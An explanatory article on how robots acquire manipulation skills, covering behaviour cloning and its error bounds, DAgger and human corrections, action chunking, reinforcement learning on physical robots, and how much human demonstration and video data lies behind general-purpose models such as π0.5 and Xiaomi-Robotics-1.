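# Where robots get their skills, and whether they can improve themselves

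## What does it mean to ask where a robot's skill comes from?

Robot learning is the branch of robotics in which a machine acquires a skill from recorded examples or from practice. In the older approach, an engineer writes out each movement, which still works well in a factory where every part arrives in the same place at the same angle. It works badly for laundry because a crumpled T-shirt has no fixed shape, and a programmer would need a rule for every way it might land on a table. Robots that fold clothes therefore mostly learn to do it, either through imitation, in which they copy recorded human actions, or through reinforcement learning, in which they try actions and adjust their behavior based on a score for each attempt.

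Both methods depend on human work, though of different kinds, and most of that work can't be seen in the result. A video of a robot folding a shirt on its own looks the same whether people recorded a thousand folds for it beforehand, judged ten thousand of its attempts, or spent a year writing a simulator for it to practise in. Asking where the skill comes from means asking what work people did to produce it.

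### One robot and one shirt

One example is the two-armed robot used in *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the robotics company Physical Intelligence. Each arm has six joints and a pincer-like gripper. One camera sits between the arms and one on each wrist. In the laundry task, the robot takes a T-shirt from a basket, flattens it, folds it and puts it on a stack in the top right corner of the table within 200 seconds.

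The *policy* is the learned function that runs this robot. It takes in the camera images, the current positions of the joints and grippers, and an instruction such as "fold the T-shirt", and it outputs the next movement. It is written $\pi(a_t \mid o_t, \ell)$, the probability of each possible action $a_t$ given what the robot senses at that moment, $o_t$, and the instruction $\ell$. The arms receive 50 commands a second, or 10,000 in a full 200-second attempt. Each command contains 14 numbers, one for each of the twelve joints and two grippers. Most recent policies output a short run of future commands at once. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026), a survey of the field, defines such a run as an action chunk.

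An *episode* is one attempt at the task. It starts with a crumpled shirt in the basket and ends when the shirt lies on the stack, when something goes wrong that can't be fixed, or when time runs out. People choose these conditions, and their choices vary. In *WARP-RM* (2026), a paper on curating training data, a similar robot has to fold both sleeves inward, fold the shirt in half twice and move it to the top left corner. The time limit is 240 seconds because that is twice the length of the longest training recording. In one strict variant of their own task, Amin and colleagues count a fold as a failure if the collar faces down, a rule based on someone's preference rather than on any property of cloth.

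A *demonstration* is a recording of a person doing the task, usually through *teleoperation*, in which an operator steers the robot's arms remotely while a computer stores the images and commands together. Folding the shirt with the robot's grippers is more awkward than folding it by hand, but the recording then contains the kind of output that the policy has to learn.

*Behaviour cloning* is the simplest way to use such recordings. It is ordinary supervised learning, and it adjusts the policy's parameters $\theta$ to solve

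$$\min_\theta \; -\sum_{(o,\,\ell,\,a)} \log \pi_\theta(a \mid o, \ell)$$

where the sum runs over all the recorded moments. In words: make the action that the operator took as probable as possible in the situation where the operator took it. The formula has no term for a folded shirt. The policy earns no credit for finishing and no penalty for dropping a sleeve, only a penalty for differing from the operator. *LeRobot* (2026), a paper describing an open-source robot-learning library, counts this as a practical attraction, since nobody has to design a reward and the robot does less risky exploring. The known weakness is that small copying errors can add up and carry the robot into situations that no recording covers.

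*Reinforcement learning* (RL) starts from the outcome. The robot tries actions, and training makes the ones that led to more *reward* more probable. The reward is a number that scores an attempt or a step of it, and the policy that RL looks for is the one with the highest expected total, $\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t r_t\right]$. In a textbook the reward is simply there. On a physical robot, as Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, point out, a person, a hand-written check or a learned model has to judge every attempt. Amin and colleagues use a person's verdict on the whole episode and let a formula do the rest:

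$$r_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{at the last step, if the episode succeeded} \\ -C & \text{at the last step, if it failed} \\ -1 & \text{at every other step} \end{cases}$$

with $C$ a large constant. Counting one step per command, a one-minute fold earns −3,000 in total and a two-minute fold −6,000, while a failure earns much less than either. So a plain yes or no from a person, plus a clock, is enough to reward speed as well as success.

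A person who labels an attempt as a success or failure supplies one bit. An operator who teleoperates the same attempt may supply 10,000 commands of 14 numbers each. Neighbouring commands are nearly identical, so the gap in information is smaller than the raw count suggests, but it is still very large. This is one reason "a human was involved" is too coarse a description to be much use.

A single verdict at the end doesn't show which of the thousands of commands deserved it. The usual tool for working this out is a *value function*, a learned estimate of the reward still to come from a given situation. The value is high when the shirt lies flat, because little work remains, and drops when a gripper lets go of a sleeve. An action's *advantage* is how much better or worse its result is than what the policy would typically achieve. Suppose the value function estimates that the shirt is 2,000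 steps from completion, and 50 steps later, after a good tug at the hem, estimates 1,800. The robot took 50 steps to reduce the estimate by 200, so the advantage of that stretch is −50 − 1,800 + 2,000 = +150 (the numbers are invented, but the arithmetic is standard). Training can now favour the tug without waiting to see the whole fold.

After each episode, a person or machine has to *reset* the scene by crumpling the shirt and putting it back in the basket. In *The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2020) argue that a reset also carries information about the task, because it determines the situations from which the policy practises succeeding. Without resets, a robot that has learned to finish a fold will spend most of its time around finished folds and get very little practice with the crumpled shirts it is supposed to handle.

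Much of this labour disappears in a *simulator*, a program that computes how the arms and the cloth move and draws what the cameras would see. One command resets the scene, and because the program holds the position of every point on the shirt, it can also check whether a fold succeeded. *FoldNet* (2025), a paper on garment folding, produces a reference fold in simulation from a perfectly laid-out garment and accepts an attempt if the points of the cloth lie within 0.4 mm of the reference on average. For real garments, it relies on human experts to judge the result. A policy that learns in simulation must then work on a physical machine, a step known as *sim-to-real transfer*.

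The last term is *vision-language-action model*, or VLA. Engineers build one by taking a model trained on images and text from the web and training it further to output robot actions. Amin and colleagues built their policy from Gemma 3, a general-purpose model with 4 billion parameters. This approach is appealing because the model can connect the word "sleeve" with pictures of sleeves before it is trained on any robot data. That knowledge also came from people, since millions of them produced the web text and images without robots in mind.

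### What people put in

The human contributions covered so far are the choice of task, demonstrations, success labels or a reward formula, resets, the simulator, and the web data behind a pretrained model. The remaining one is the *correction*, a stretch of an episode in which an operator watching the robot work by itself takes over to steer it out of trouble, say when it is about to drag the shirt off the table. The policy can then learn from the recording how to recover from its own mistake. According to Amin and colleagues, corrections help with large mistakes but do little for subtler things such as overall speed. They also say that taking over mid-task is disruptive and that operators do it with uneven quality.

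The two main methods use these contributions in very different ways, and RL itself works differently on a physical robot than in a simulator.

| What people supply | Imitation | RL in simulation | RL on a physical robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of task | Required | Required | Required |
| Demonstrations | Required, in quantity | Optional | Optional, a common starting point |
| Corrections | Optional | Optional, seldom used | Optional |
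| Success labels or a reward formula | Not needed for basic copying; needed to test the result | Required: a formula, which the software applies | Required: a person, a sensor or a learned judge for every attempt |
| Resets | Between recordings | Automatic | Required in most set-ups |
| Simulator | Not needed | Required | Not needed |
| Web data | Only for a pretrained model | Only for a pretrained model | Only for a pretrained model |

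The table includes both one-time and recurring work. A simulator or a reward formula may take months to write, but after that a million episodes take only computing time. Training on a physical robot requires new resets and labels for every shirt. This is the main reason the two RL columns feel like different subjects in practice, although the mathematics is the same.

When one row is blank, people have often done extra work that belongs in another. Zhu and colleagues describe laboratories that replaced human judges and helpers with motion-capture systems to track objects, a sensor on a door to score its opening, and a second robot to pick up balls that the first one dropped. Someone had to build each setup for a single task. Zhu and colleagues instead have a person provide pictures of the finished result, from which a classifier learns to tell success from failure. The person no longer sits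 beside the robot during practice, but still sets the standard of success in advance.

Demonstrations can also come from a program instead of a human operator. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *FoldNet++*, used a rule-based program to generate 120,000 episodes of T-shirt folding and unfolding in simulation. Rules can handle cloth there because each simulated shirt comes with labelled key points, so the program can look up where to grip. The policy still learns by copying, but it copies a procedure that people wrote. Counting teleoperation hours would therefore wrongly put the human share at zero.

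The table omits some contributions because every method needs them. Zhou, Yang and colleagues note in *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) that people also diagnose unfamiliar failures, design the training pipeline and decide which new version of the policy to adopt. A robot that does its work with a high degree of autonomy can therefore still depend on people for almost all of its improvement.

### Three questions that people run together

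Arguments about whether robots "teach themselves" often confuse three questions: who supplied the training signal, whether the robot can become better than its teachers, and whether it can learn skills that nobody showed it. Answering one does little to answer the others.

Suppose a robot practises folding while a person presses a button after every success. The person does all the judging, but the robot may come to fold faster than any operator did, because the person rewards any fold that works, including one that uses a quicker grasp no operator used. Amin and colleagues hold that a policy trained by imitation can at best match its demonstrations, and they aim to use practice to exceed the speed and robustness of teleoperation. Teleoperators work through two pincers, so someone folding a shirt by hand would easily exceed that level too.

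A robot trained only to copy recordings of shirts and towels being folded might manage a rough fold when given a pair of trousers. It would have done something nobody showed it, even though its training signal came entirely from people, and it would have done it worse than any of its teachers. Another robot might spend a month making its usual fold more reliable, judging its own attempts with a camera and a learned classifier. That robot would have improved with little human involvement, but it would not have learned a new skill.

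The question about new skills is the hardest to make precise, because novelty comes in degrees. A shirt in an unfamiliar colour is barely new, and a garment with a different cut is somewhat new. Flicking a shirt through the air so that it lands flat, when every recording shows the grippers tugging at its edges, would be a new motion, which is closer to what most people mean by a new skill. Even then, it is hard to establish that nobody demonstrated the motion. Kadam and Parsa trace the training data of VLAs to teleoperation, web data, human video, simulation and the robots' own attempts. If the video included someone flicking a bedsheet, then a person did demonstrate the motion, though not to a robot.

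Reinforcement learning is also limited because a reward can only strengthen an action that the robot tries. The *support* of a policy is the set of actions to which it gives a non-negligible probability in a given situation. If the flick lies outside the support, the robot will almost never try it, so flicking won't be rewarded. More practice won't help unless something widens the range of actions the robot tries.

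### What counts as self-improvement

*Self-improvement* is a lasting gain in later attempts that comes from the robot's own experience. If the gripper misses the hem and the robot notices and grasps again, that is adaptation within an attempt, not self-improvement. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Han, Luo and colleagues, 2026) counts a change as a retained gain only if it survives the reset into later, independent attempts. If the robot folds better next week because operators recorded 500 more demonstrations, the gain lasts, but it comes from the operators' experience. Recursive self-improvement is a much stronger claim, which requires the system also to revise its own learning procedure and keep using the revision.

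Zhou and colleagues set a stricter standard for ordinary self-improvement. The robot must score higher at the end than at the start on tasks that its improvement process could not read, train on or modify. The gain must depend on what happened when the robot acted, either in the world or in a physics simulator. No person may change the policy, its supporting software or the improvement procedure along the way. This last condition excludes a robot whose engineers adjust its training code between rounds, even if it learned only from its own attempts. The broader definition includes such a robot, so anyone who uses that definition should report the human contribution alongside the gain.

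A robot's skill normally comes from more than one source. Suppose a robot practises folding for a week, an operator corrects it 200 times, and it gets better. Both the practice and the corrections contributed, but the final success rate is not enough to tell how much each one helped. To find out, someone has to train a second copy on the same practice without the corrections and compare the two.

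## How far can a robot get by copying people?

Behaviour cloning measures the policy's errors only in situations that operators got into while recording. Once the robot runs by itself, its own actions determine what it sees next. If a gripper closes a centimetre short of the hem, the shirt ends up in a position that competent operators rarely produced. The policy has few examples to copy there, so its next action is likely to be worse, which takes the robot still further from the recorded situations. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that a low imitation error therefore doesn't guarantee success. Success also depends on whether the demonstrations cover the situations the robot meets.

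### A van whose driver was too good

ALVINN was a small, early neural network that steered a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University. It took in a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels, passed it through five hidden units and produced a steering direction. Pomerleau (1988), in *ALVINN*, trained it on simulated pictures of roads. These took hours to generate, and a network trained on gentle simulated bends did badly on a sharp real one. *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, also by Pomerleau, then switched to a human teacher, who drove the van at about 4 miles per hour for five minutes while the network learned to match the steering.

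The driver kept to the middle of the road, so the network had no examples of how to get back there. Pomerleau made 14 extra copies of each image, shifted to look as if the van were up to 1.75 m to the left or right, in steps of 25 cm. A formula adjusted the steering direction for each copy. The network could then learn to recover without anyone swerving on purpose.

The trick works for driving because simple geometry gives the steering needed to return to the centre of the road. But shifting a picture of a half-dropped sleeve doesn't provide the gripper movements needed to recover it, so for most manipulation tasks a person has to demonstrate the recovery.

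### How fast errors can add up

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, put a bound on the damage. Suppose an episode has $T$ steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and let $\varepsilon$ be the probability that the policy picks a different action from the expert, averaged over the situations that the expert visits. Write $J(\pi)$ for the expected total cost of an episode under the learned policy and $J(\pi^*)$ for the same under the expert. Then

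$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon.$$

The chance that the robot slips at least once during the episode is at most $T\varepsilon$. In the worst case, it gets every step after the first slip wrong, which adds at most $T$ mistakes. Multiplying the two gives an upper bound of $T^2\varepsilon$ on the expected number of extra mistakes. The actual number can be lower, but *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) points to problems where it does grow with the square of $T$.

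Their own method, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), changes where the labels come from. It starts with ordinary demonstrations and a policy trained on them. That policy then runs, and the expert states what the right action would have been in each situation it reached. The new labels join the old data, training starts again on everything, and the cycle repeats. Ross and colleagues tried this on a racing game with a human expert and on Super Mario Bros. with a planning program as the expert. The guarantee becomes

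$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon_N + O(1).$$

Here $\varepsilon_N$ is the average error of the best single policy on all the situations collected over $N$ rounds, and $O(1)$ is a term that doesn't grow with $T$. The *recoverability constant* $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards.

In an episode of 1,000 steps, or 20 seconds at 50 commands a second, an error rate of 0.0001 means about one slip every ten episodes. The cloning bound allows an extra cost of $1000^2 \times 0.0001 = 100$, equivalent to wasting a tenth of the steps. With the same error rate, the main term of the DAgger bound is $0.1u$. If the expert can undo any slip at a cost of 10, this term is 1. But if a slip can throw the shirt off the table and out of reach, correct labels help little because even the expert couldn't recover, so $u$ may be close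 to 1,000 and the bound returns to about 100.

Using the same $\varepsilon$ in both bounds makes DAgger look better than it should, because DAgger's policy has to fit the awkward situations as well as the normal ones. The proof also assumes an expert who can label any situation, a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uT$, plenty of data in each round and a strongly convex loss, which deep networks generally don't have.

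### Letting a person take over

A planning program can label thousands of situations after the fact, but a person would have to specify 14 joint and gripper values, 50 times a second, for a robot that is doing something else. *Human-gated DAgger* avoids this by taking its new labels from corrections, like those that Amin and colleagues use for their laundry robot. The operator takes over when the robot errs and hands control back once the task is on track again.

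The operator now decides which situations get labels, and the corrections reflect the operator's habits. Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, ran a semi-automatic version in a simulator, where a robot had to screw a leg into a table top. For each failed episode, someone marked when help should have come, and an expert's correction started from there. Three rounds of 40 corrections mainly fixed simple manipulation failures, such as missed insertions. But when the expert's own behaviour included pauses and repeated alignment, the policy kept lining up the leg without picking it up.

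An operator can also record recoveries without watching the policy. The operator demonstrates the task while software adds small random disturbances to the commands, so the recording shows how the operator responds to them. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions about the physics, such noise can replace repeated queries to the expert.

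### Predicting several actions at once

In addition to any corrections, most robot policies today predict a chunk of several actions at a time and execute some or all of it before using a new observation. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, measured how much chunking helps on simulated manipulation tasks. They also tested a "delayed" policy, which chooses a new action at every step using an image from several steps earlier.

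| Success rate, % | One action at a time | Chunks | Delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 (90 tasks) | 68.9 | 89.2 | 94.0 |
| Libero-10 | 19.8 | 88.7 | 86.8 |
| Robomimic Can | 83.7 | 97.2 | 93.5 |
| Robomimic Tool Hang | 28.0 | 75.2 | 51.6 |

Lazzati and colleagues argue that chunking helps because the policy acts on an older image, which shows the scene before the latest errors have built up and so looks more like the demonstrations. The delayed policy decides at every step and still does about as well as chunking on the Libero tasks, which undermines the usual explanation that making one decision per chunk gives a policy fewer chances to go astray. Delay alone isn't enough on Tool Hang. There they also credit training on chunks, which teaches the policy to predict each action from images of many different ages, so that it behaves like a group of predictors. Picking one of those ages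 at random at every step brought the Tool Hang score back up to 71.8%.

Pauses in human demonstrations are also hard to copy. In one Libero task the robot has to open a drawer, and the demonstrators stopped for several steps at the handle before pulling. The scene looks the same throughout the pause, so a policy that sees only the current image can't tell how long it has been waiting. It learns to move with some probability at each step, and may pull too soon. A policy that predicts a chunk of actions at once can include the whole pause and the pull that follows in a single chunk.

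Zeng and colleagues tested this by replacing the human demonstrators with programs whose next action depended only on what the policy could see. Across four simulated tasks, the policies did best when they looked again after every action or almost every action. Giving a policy a longer memory had a similar effect with human demonstrators, and it also helped on two physical tasks, including tipping a single pill out of a bottle. Compounding errors appeared when data were scarce. With 100 demonstrations of the table-leg task, even the policy trained on the simple program worked best when it executed four actions at a time. From 200 demonstrations upward, the demonstrators' hidden habits mattered more. That comparison comes from one simulated task, so it is weak evidence about robots in general.

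Chunking doesn't teach a robot to recover from errors, and the robot can't react during a long chunk. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (2026) found few states from which an error in a chunked system clearly died out. Where the measurement gave a clear result, errors often grew. The paper recommends training recovery explicitly rather than hoping it emerges from imitation.

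The other common change concerns how the policy represents its choices. Suppose half the operators grip the left sleeve first and half the right. A policy trained to minimise squared error learns the average, and reaches for the cloth in between. A *diffusion policy* starts from random numbers and refines them in several steps into an action chunk, so it can arrive at either sleeve. A *flow policy* does much the same with a simpler recipe. Training mixes random noise $z$ with a recorded chunk $a$,

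$$x_s = (1-s)\,z + s\,a, \qquad 0 \le s \le 1,$$

and teaches the network to predict the direction $a - z$ from the mixture, the value of $s$ and the robot's observation. At run time the policy starts from fresh noise and follows the predicted directions to an action.

The sleeve example illustrates the standard argument for these policies, but that may not be the main reason they work. Lazzati and colleagues found little sign of such separate options in the diffusion policies they trained.

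### When the old bound applies

Two later results pull in opposite directions. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that cloning can avoid the quadratic cost altogether. They look at the probability that the policy departs from the expert anywhere in an episode, instead of the error at each step. Until the first departure the two have seen exactly the same situations, so it makes no difference which of them is in control, and drift doesn't enter the calculation. If the total reward of an episode lies between 0 and $R$, the loss is at most $R$ times that probability. With $n$ demonstrations, cloning by log-probability then achieves, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

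$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le \frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

where $J$ now stands for reward rather than cost and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the learner chooses among. The length of the episode no longer appears. It comes back only if $R$ grows with it, or if longer tasks need a richer set of policies.

In the worked example, a 0.0001 chance of error at each of 1,000 steps gives the robot at most a 10% chance of making any error. If only the folded shirt counts, the success rate can fall by at most 10 percentage points. The figure of 100 comes from adding a separate penalty for every step after the first error.

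Foster and colleagues assume that the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, that the learner's set of policies includes the expert's, and that the learner uses the same parameters at every step. They also prove that, under those conditions, querying the expert during practice, as DAgger does, brings no general improvement. A human operator breaks the first two conditions, because people vary and remember things that the robot's cameras don't show. The quadratic dependence can return when the expert's behavior varies.

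The harder problem is that motor commands are continuous. If the expert has one exact command for each situation, a policy that sets a joint a hundredth of a degree away from the expert's angle has already departed from the expert. Almost any learned policy therefore departs at once, which makes the bound useless. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) constructs tasks in which the expert is smooth and predictable and disturbances die away by themselves. Even in these tasks, any smooth policy that outputs one action per situation makes larger errors in use than on the expert's data, by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task.

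The proof uses two hypothetical machines that the learner can't tell apart from the demonstrations. Each machine has its own expert, whose corrections stabilise that machine but would destabilise the other. Doing nothing would be safe on both, but it wouldn't imitate either expert. A policy that acts enough like the experts to count as imitation destabilises one of the machines. In a simulation of such a system, random commands eventually did better than every learned policy.

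The result has exceptions, and two of them are already common practice. The proof doesn't cover chunked policies or diffusion policies, and both did better than plain cloning in the simulation. Demonstrations spread widely enough around the expert's usual path also prevent errors from growing exponentially, which fits with Pomerleau's shifted images. If the physics itself is unstable, though, no learning method can rule out exponential growth using demonstrations alone.

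How far copying can take a robot depends mainly on whether the policy can match the expert exactly, how varied the data are and whether the physics amplifies mistakes. Robot policies usually can't match the expert exactly, so Simchowitz and colleagues' result is the better guide to what can go wrong, though it describes a worst case. Foster and colleagues trained a simulated two-legged walker with continuous controls and found no growth in error as episodes got longer. However, their expert and imitator were networks of the same design, which is about as favourable as conditions for imitation get.

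### Can an imitator beat its teachers?

The bounds measure a policy against its expert. Amin and colleagues argue that imitation can at best match its demonstrations, which is about right for speed but too strict for reliability.

A robot can outperform the people it copies by averaging out their mistakes. If each operator's command is the ideal command plus a random error that averages zero, a policy trained to minimize squared error approaches the ideal command as data accumulate, and it can end up steadier than any of its teachers. This fails when the operators share a bad habit, or when there are two good options and their average is a bad one. A diffusion policy handles the two options well, but it may also reproduce the random errors, because it is trained to match the full distribution of commands.

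Selecting good episodes also helps. Suppose operators use two grasps equally often, one that works 90% of the time and one that works 50% of the time, for an overall success rate of 70%. If training keeps only the successes, 64% of the remaining episodes use the better grasp, and a policy that copies this mixture perfectly will succeed 76% of the time. Filtering by outcome can therefore raise the policy above the average teacher. In this example it can never raise it above 90%, because it only changes how often the policy uses grasps already in the data. Filtering also requires each episode to be labelled as a success or failure. Zeng and colleagues suspect that discarding an expert's failures can also leave behaviour that is harder for a policy with a short memory to copy.

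A robot can sometimes perform a copied skill faster than its teacher did. ALVINN's teacher drove at about 4 miles per hour, and the trained network steered the van at up to 20, the fastest the van could go. It had copied only steering, and the right direction on a quiet road is much the same at both speeds. Speeding up a robot arm is harder. Software can send the commands for a 60-second shirt fold in 30 seconds, which may work while the arm moves through empty air. But cloth swings and motors lag, so the shirt no longer responds as it did in the recording, and the robot soon ends up in situations that nobody demonstrated.

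Speed is hard to improve by imitation because the robot is trained to copy an operator's pause at the drawer handle just as it copies the pull that opens the drawer. Averaging won't remove a pause that every operator makes. An engineer can cut the pauses out or keep only the fastest tenth of the recordings, which moves the policy towards the best recorded folds but leaves less data and fewer examples of recovery. Corrections don't solve the problem either, since an operator has no reason to step in when a fold is slow but works.

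## How much human data lies behind today's general-purpose robots?

The table-leg experiment used a few hundred demonstrations of a single task. A general-purpose robot has to do many tasks in rooms its developers have never visited, and nobody can record demonstrations with every object in every setting. Developers therefore draw on knowledge from the web and record far more demonstrations, increasingly without a robot present.

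### Building a vision-language-action model

Physical Intelligence, the company behind the laundry robot, described the make-up of an earlier model in some detail. In *π0.5*, Black, Brown and colleagues (2025) wanted two-armed wheeled robots to tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in the training data.

Black and colleagues started from a vision-language model, a network that takes in images and text and writes text one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word from a fixed list. They also compressed each action chunk into tokens, so predicting the next arm movement becomes the same kind of problem as predicting the next word. One network can then learn from a captioned photograph, a picture with the cups marked, and a recording of a robot picking up a cup.

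Writing out movements token by token is too slow for a robot that needs 50 commands a second. After 280,000 training steps, they therefore attached an *action expert*, a smaller module that uses the flow recipe from the previous section to produce 50 commands, enough for one second of movement, in ten steps. A further 80,000 steps trained text and movement together. In the notation used earlier, the loss is

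$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p_\theta(\text{tokens} \mid o, \ell) \;+\; \alpha\,\big\lVert (a - z) - v_\theta(x_s, s, o, \ell) \big\rVert^2 .$$

The first term is the usual penalty for predicting the wrong token. The second is the flow penalty, where $v_\theta$ is the direction the network predicts. The weight $\alpha$ is 0 in the first stage of training and 10 in the second. Neither term is a reward, so the policy still learns by imitation, even with its knowledge from the web.

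When the robot runs, the model works in two steps:

$$\pi_\theta(a, \hat\ell \mid o, \ell) = \pi_\theta(a \mid o, \hat\ell)\;\pi_\theta(\hat\ell \mid o, \ell).$$

The model first turns an instruction $\ell$, such as "clean the bedroom", into a written subtask $\hat\ell$, such as "pick up the pillow". It then chooses a movement $a$ based only on the subtask and what the robot senses. This split lets the model learn which subtask comes next from web images and written labels, and how to grip from recordings from quite different robots.

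### What went into π0.5, and what came out

Only about 400 hours of the training data came from wheeled robots doing household tasks, in about 100 homes. In the first stage of training, 97.6% of the examples came from other sources. Some came from stationary arms, which are light enough to carry into many more homes. Others came from various laboratory robots doing tasks from folding shirts to grinding coffee beans. The rest included a public collection of robot data and web images with captions, questions or marked objects.

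People also did a lot of work that isn't counted in those hours. Annotators labelled the subtasks by hand in every robot recording that had more than one. For the second stage, expert users told the robot which subtask to do next while the learned policy moved its arms. These spoken demonstrations made up only about 11% of the wheeled robots' examples of subtask choice, but performance dropped clearly without them. With them, the model did better than a version in which a human expert chose the subtasks. Performance was worst when GPT-4, a general-purpose language model from OpenAI, chose them.

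Black and colleagues then tested the robots in three real homes. They ran each task ten times and scored it by the share of steps the robot completed, so putting half the dishes in the sink counted as about 50%. They report that the robots consistently succeeded at putting items in a drawer, dishes in the sink and clothes in a laundry basket, which each took about two to five minutes.

Most of their comparisons took place in mock rooms that were also missing from the training data. In one of them, the robot had to pick out a named object and put it in the right place. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025), a post that accompanies the paper, gives the success rates for models trained without one of the data sources:

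| Success rate, % | Familiar kinds of object | Unfamiliar kinds of object |
|---|---|---|
| All data | 83 | 94 |
| Without web data | 82 | 74 |
| Without laboratory robots | 67 | 49 |
| Without stationary arms in other homes | 57 | 31 |

The full model did better on unfamiliar objects than on familiar ones, probably because of which objects the testers chose, so the rows are safer to compare than the columns. Web data made almost no difference on familiar kinds of object but added 20 points on unfamiliar ones. Data from stationary arms mattered most, even though those arms can't move around a kitchen. The 400 hours were enough to teach a robot to tidy a stranger's home when combined with a much larger collection from other machines, which doesn't show that they would be enough alone.

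Black and colleagues also varied the number of places in the wheeled-robot data from 3 to 104, but gave each model the same number of distinct training samples. Performance generally rose with the number of places. With 104 places, it was close to that of a control model trained on data from the test rooms. For these tasks, training in many places removed most of the difficulty of working in an unfamiliar room.

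The tasks were familiar. Physical Intelligence writes that the goal was to work in new settings rather than to learn new skills. Even so, the robots struggled with unfamiliar drawer handles, lost sight of a spill when an arm blocked the camera, and sometimes opened and closed the same drawer several times.

### What developers count as an hour of data

Teleoperation requires a robot, an operator and space for both. With a handheld gripper, people can collect data without a robot. The person holds a device with the same kind of pincer as the robot's, and cameras record the scene while the device records its own path. The Decoder's *Xiaomi-Robotics-1 shows that more data beats bigger models* describes people using such grippers in kitchens, shops and factories. Ordinary video from a head-mounted camera is even cheaper to collect, but it contains no robot commands.

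Nearly all of the figures below come from the developers. *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* (2025) and *GEN-1* (2026) are announcements by the robotics company Generalist. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) is a paper from the electronics maker Xiaomi, and Dyna Robotics (2026) gave its total in a press release. The newsletter topicqueue, in *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames*, relays the figures for JoyAI-RA 0.5, a model from the Chinese retailer JD.

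| Model | Hours, by the developer's own count | What those hours contain | Further robot or task data |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 (April 2025) | About 400 | Robot actions, wheeled robots only | A larger amount from other robots |
| GEN-0 (November 2025) | 270,000 | Recordings from devices worn by people | 5.6 to over 550 hours of task data in tests |
| GEN-1 (April 2026) | Over 500,000 | Recordings from devices worn by people | About 1 hour per task |
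| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 (July 2026) | Over 100,000 | Recordings from handheld grippers | About 10,000 hours, mostly robot actions |
| JoyAI-RA 0.5 (2026) | Over 53,000 | First-person human video | Over 8,000 hours of robot demonstrations |
| DYNA-2 (August 2026) | Over 1 million | First-person human video | Up to 10 hours per task |

The hours in these totals differ in how much usable information they contain. An hour of teleoperation contains every command the robot needs. A handheld gripper records its own path but not the joint angles a particular arm would need to follow it. With video of bare hands, even the grip has to be guessed. It is also unclear whether some of the hours came from robots. Generalist's announcement of GEN-0 attributes its data to "data collection devices and robots", while the later one states that both models were pretrained without any robot data.

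Claims of "no robot data" apply only to pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Every model in the table was trained on robot data before it did useful work. Xiaomi used more than 7,200 hours recorded on its own robots, far more than the wheeled-robot share of π0.5's training data.

### Getting actions out of video

Behaviour cloning needs a recorded action to copy, and a video of someone folding a towel doesn't include one. *GR00T N1* (2025), a paper on a model for humanoid robots, describes two ways to supply the missing actions. One is an *inverse dynamics model*, a network that infers an action from the frames before and after it. The other is a learned codebook of *latent actions*, abstract codes that summarise how one frame changes into the next. Training can then treat the person in the video as another type of robot.

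DYNA-2 also uses estimated actions, although the company speaks of "pure video". According to topicqueue, the annotation software tracks each hand in three dimensions and derives approximate actions from the wrist's position and the state of the grasp. The model also learns to predict future frames, for which the video itself provides the answer. That makes it a *world-action model*, which predicts both what will happen and what to do.

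A model that predicts the next frames can also learn from clumsy recordings. *LDA-1B* (2026), a paper on a related design, argues that scaling up behaviour cloning restricts learning to high-quality demonstrations and wastes much of the other data. A video of someone dropping a towel is a bad example to copy, but it still shows how a towel falls.

### What more data buys

*Xiaomi-Robotics-1* contains one of the clearer tests. Its developers pretrained five copies of a 5-billion-parameter model on different amounts of handheld recordings, from none to 20,000 hours, then gave all five the same training on robot data. They tested the models on four tasks, including packing a bag and putting away shoes. The robot data included these tasks, but not the rooms or particular objects used in the test.

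| Handheld recordings in pretraining | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 26% |
| 2,500 hours | 53% |
| 10,000 hours | 69% |
| 20,000 hours | 75% |

The first 2,500 hours of handheld data raised the success rate by 27 percentage points, and the next 17,500 raised it by another 22. The last doubling cut the failure rate from 31% to 25%, so more data was still helping. Without handheld data the robot never managed the shoes, and with all 20,000 hours it succeeded 75% of the time. At that amount of data, success also rose with model size, from 61% at 2 billion parameters to 79% at 10 billion. The study used only a fifth of the company's data, so it doesn't show what the other 80,000 hours added.

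Pretraining also reduces how much robot data a new task needs. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* describes a test on four tasks, such as refilling a printer with paper, that were absent from the developers' own robot recordings. The developers collected an average of under ten hours of data per task. In ten attempts at each task, their model succeeded 30 times out of 40 (75%) and π0.5 succeeded 16 times (40%). The difference is large enough to take seriously, though Xiaomi's developers ran the test themselves.

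Generalist fitted a formula to its own results. If $D$ is the amount of pretraining data, the error on a later task follows

$$L(D) = \left(\frac{D_c}{D}\right)^{\alpha_D},$$

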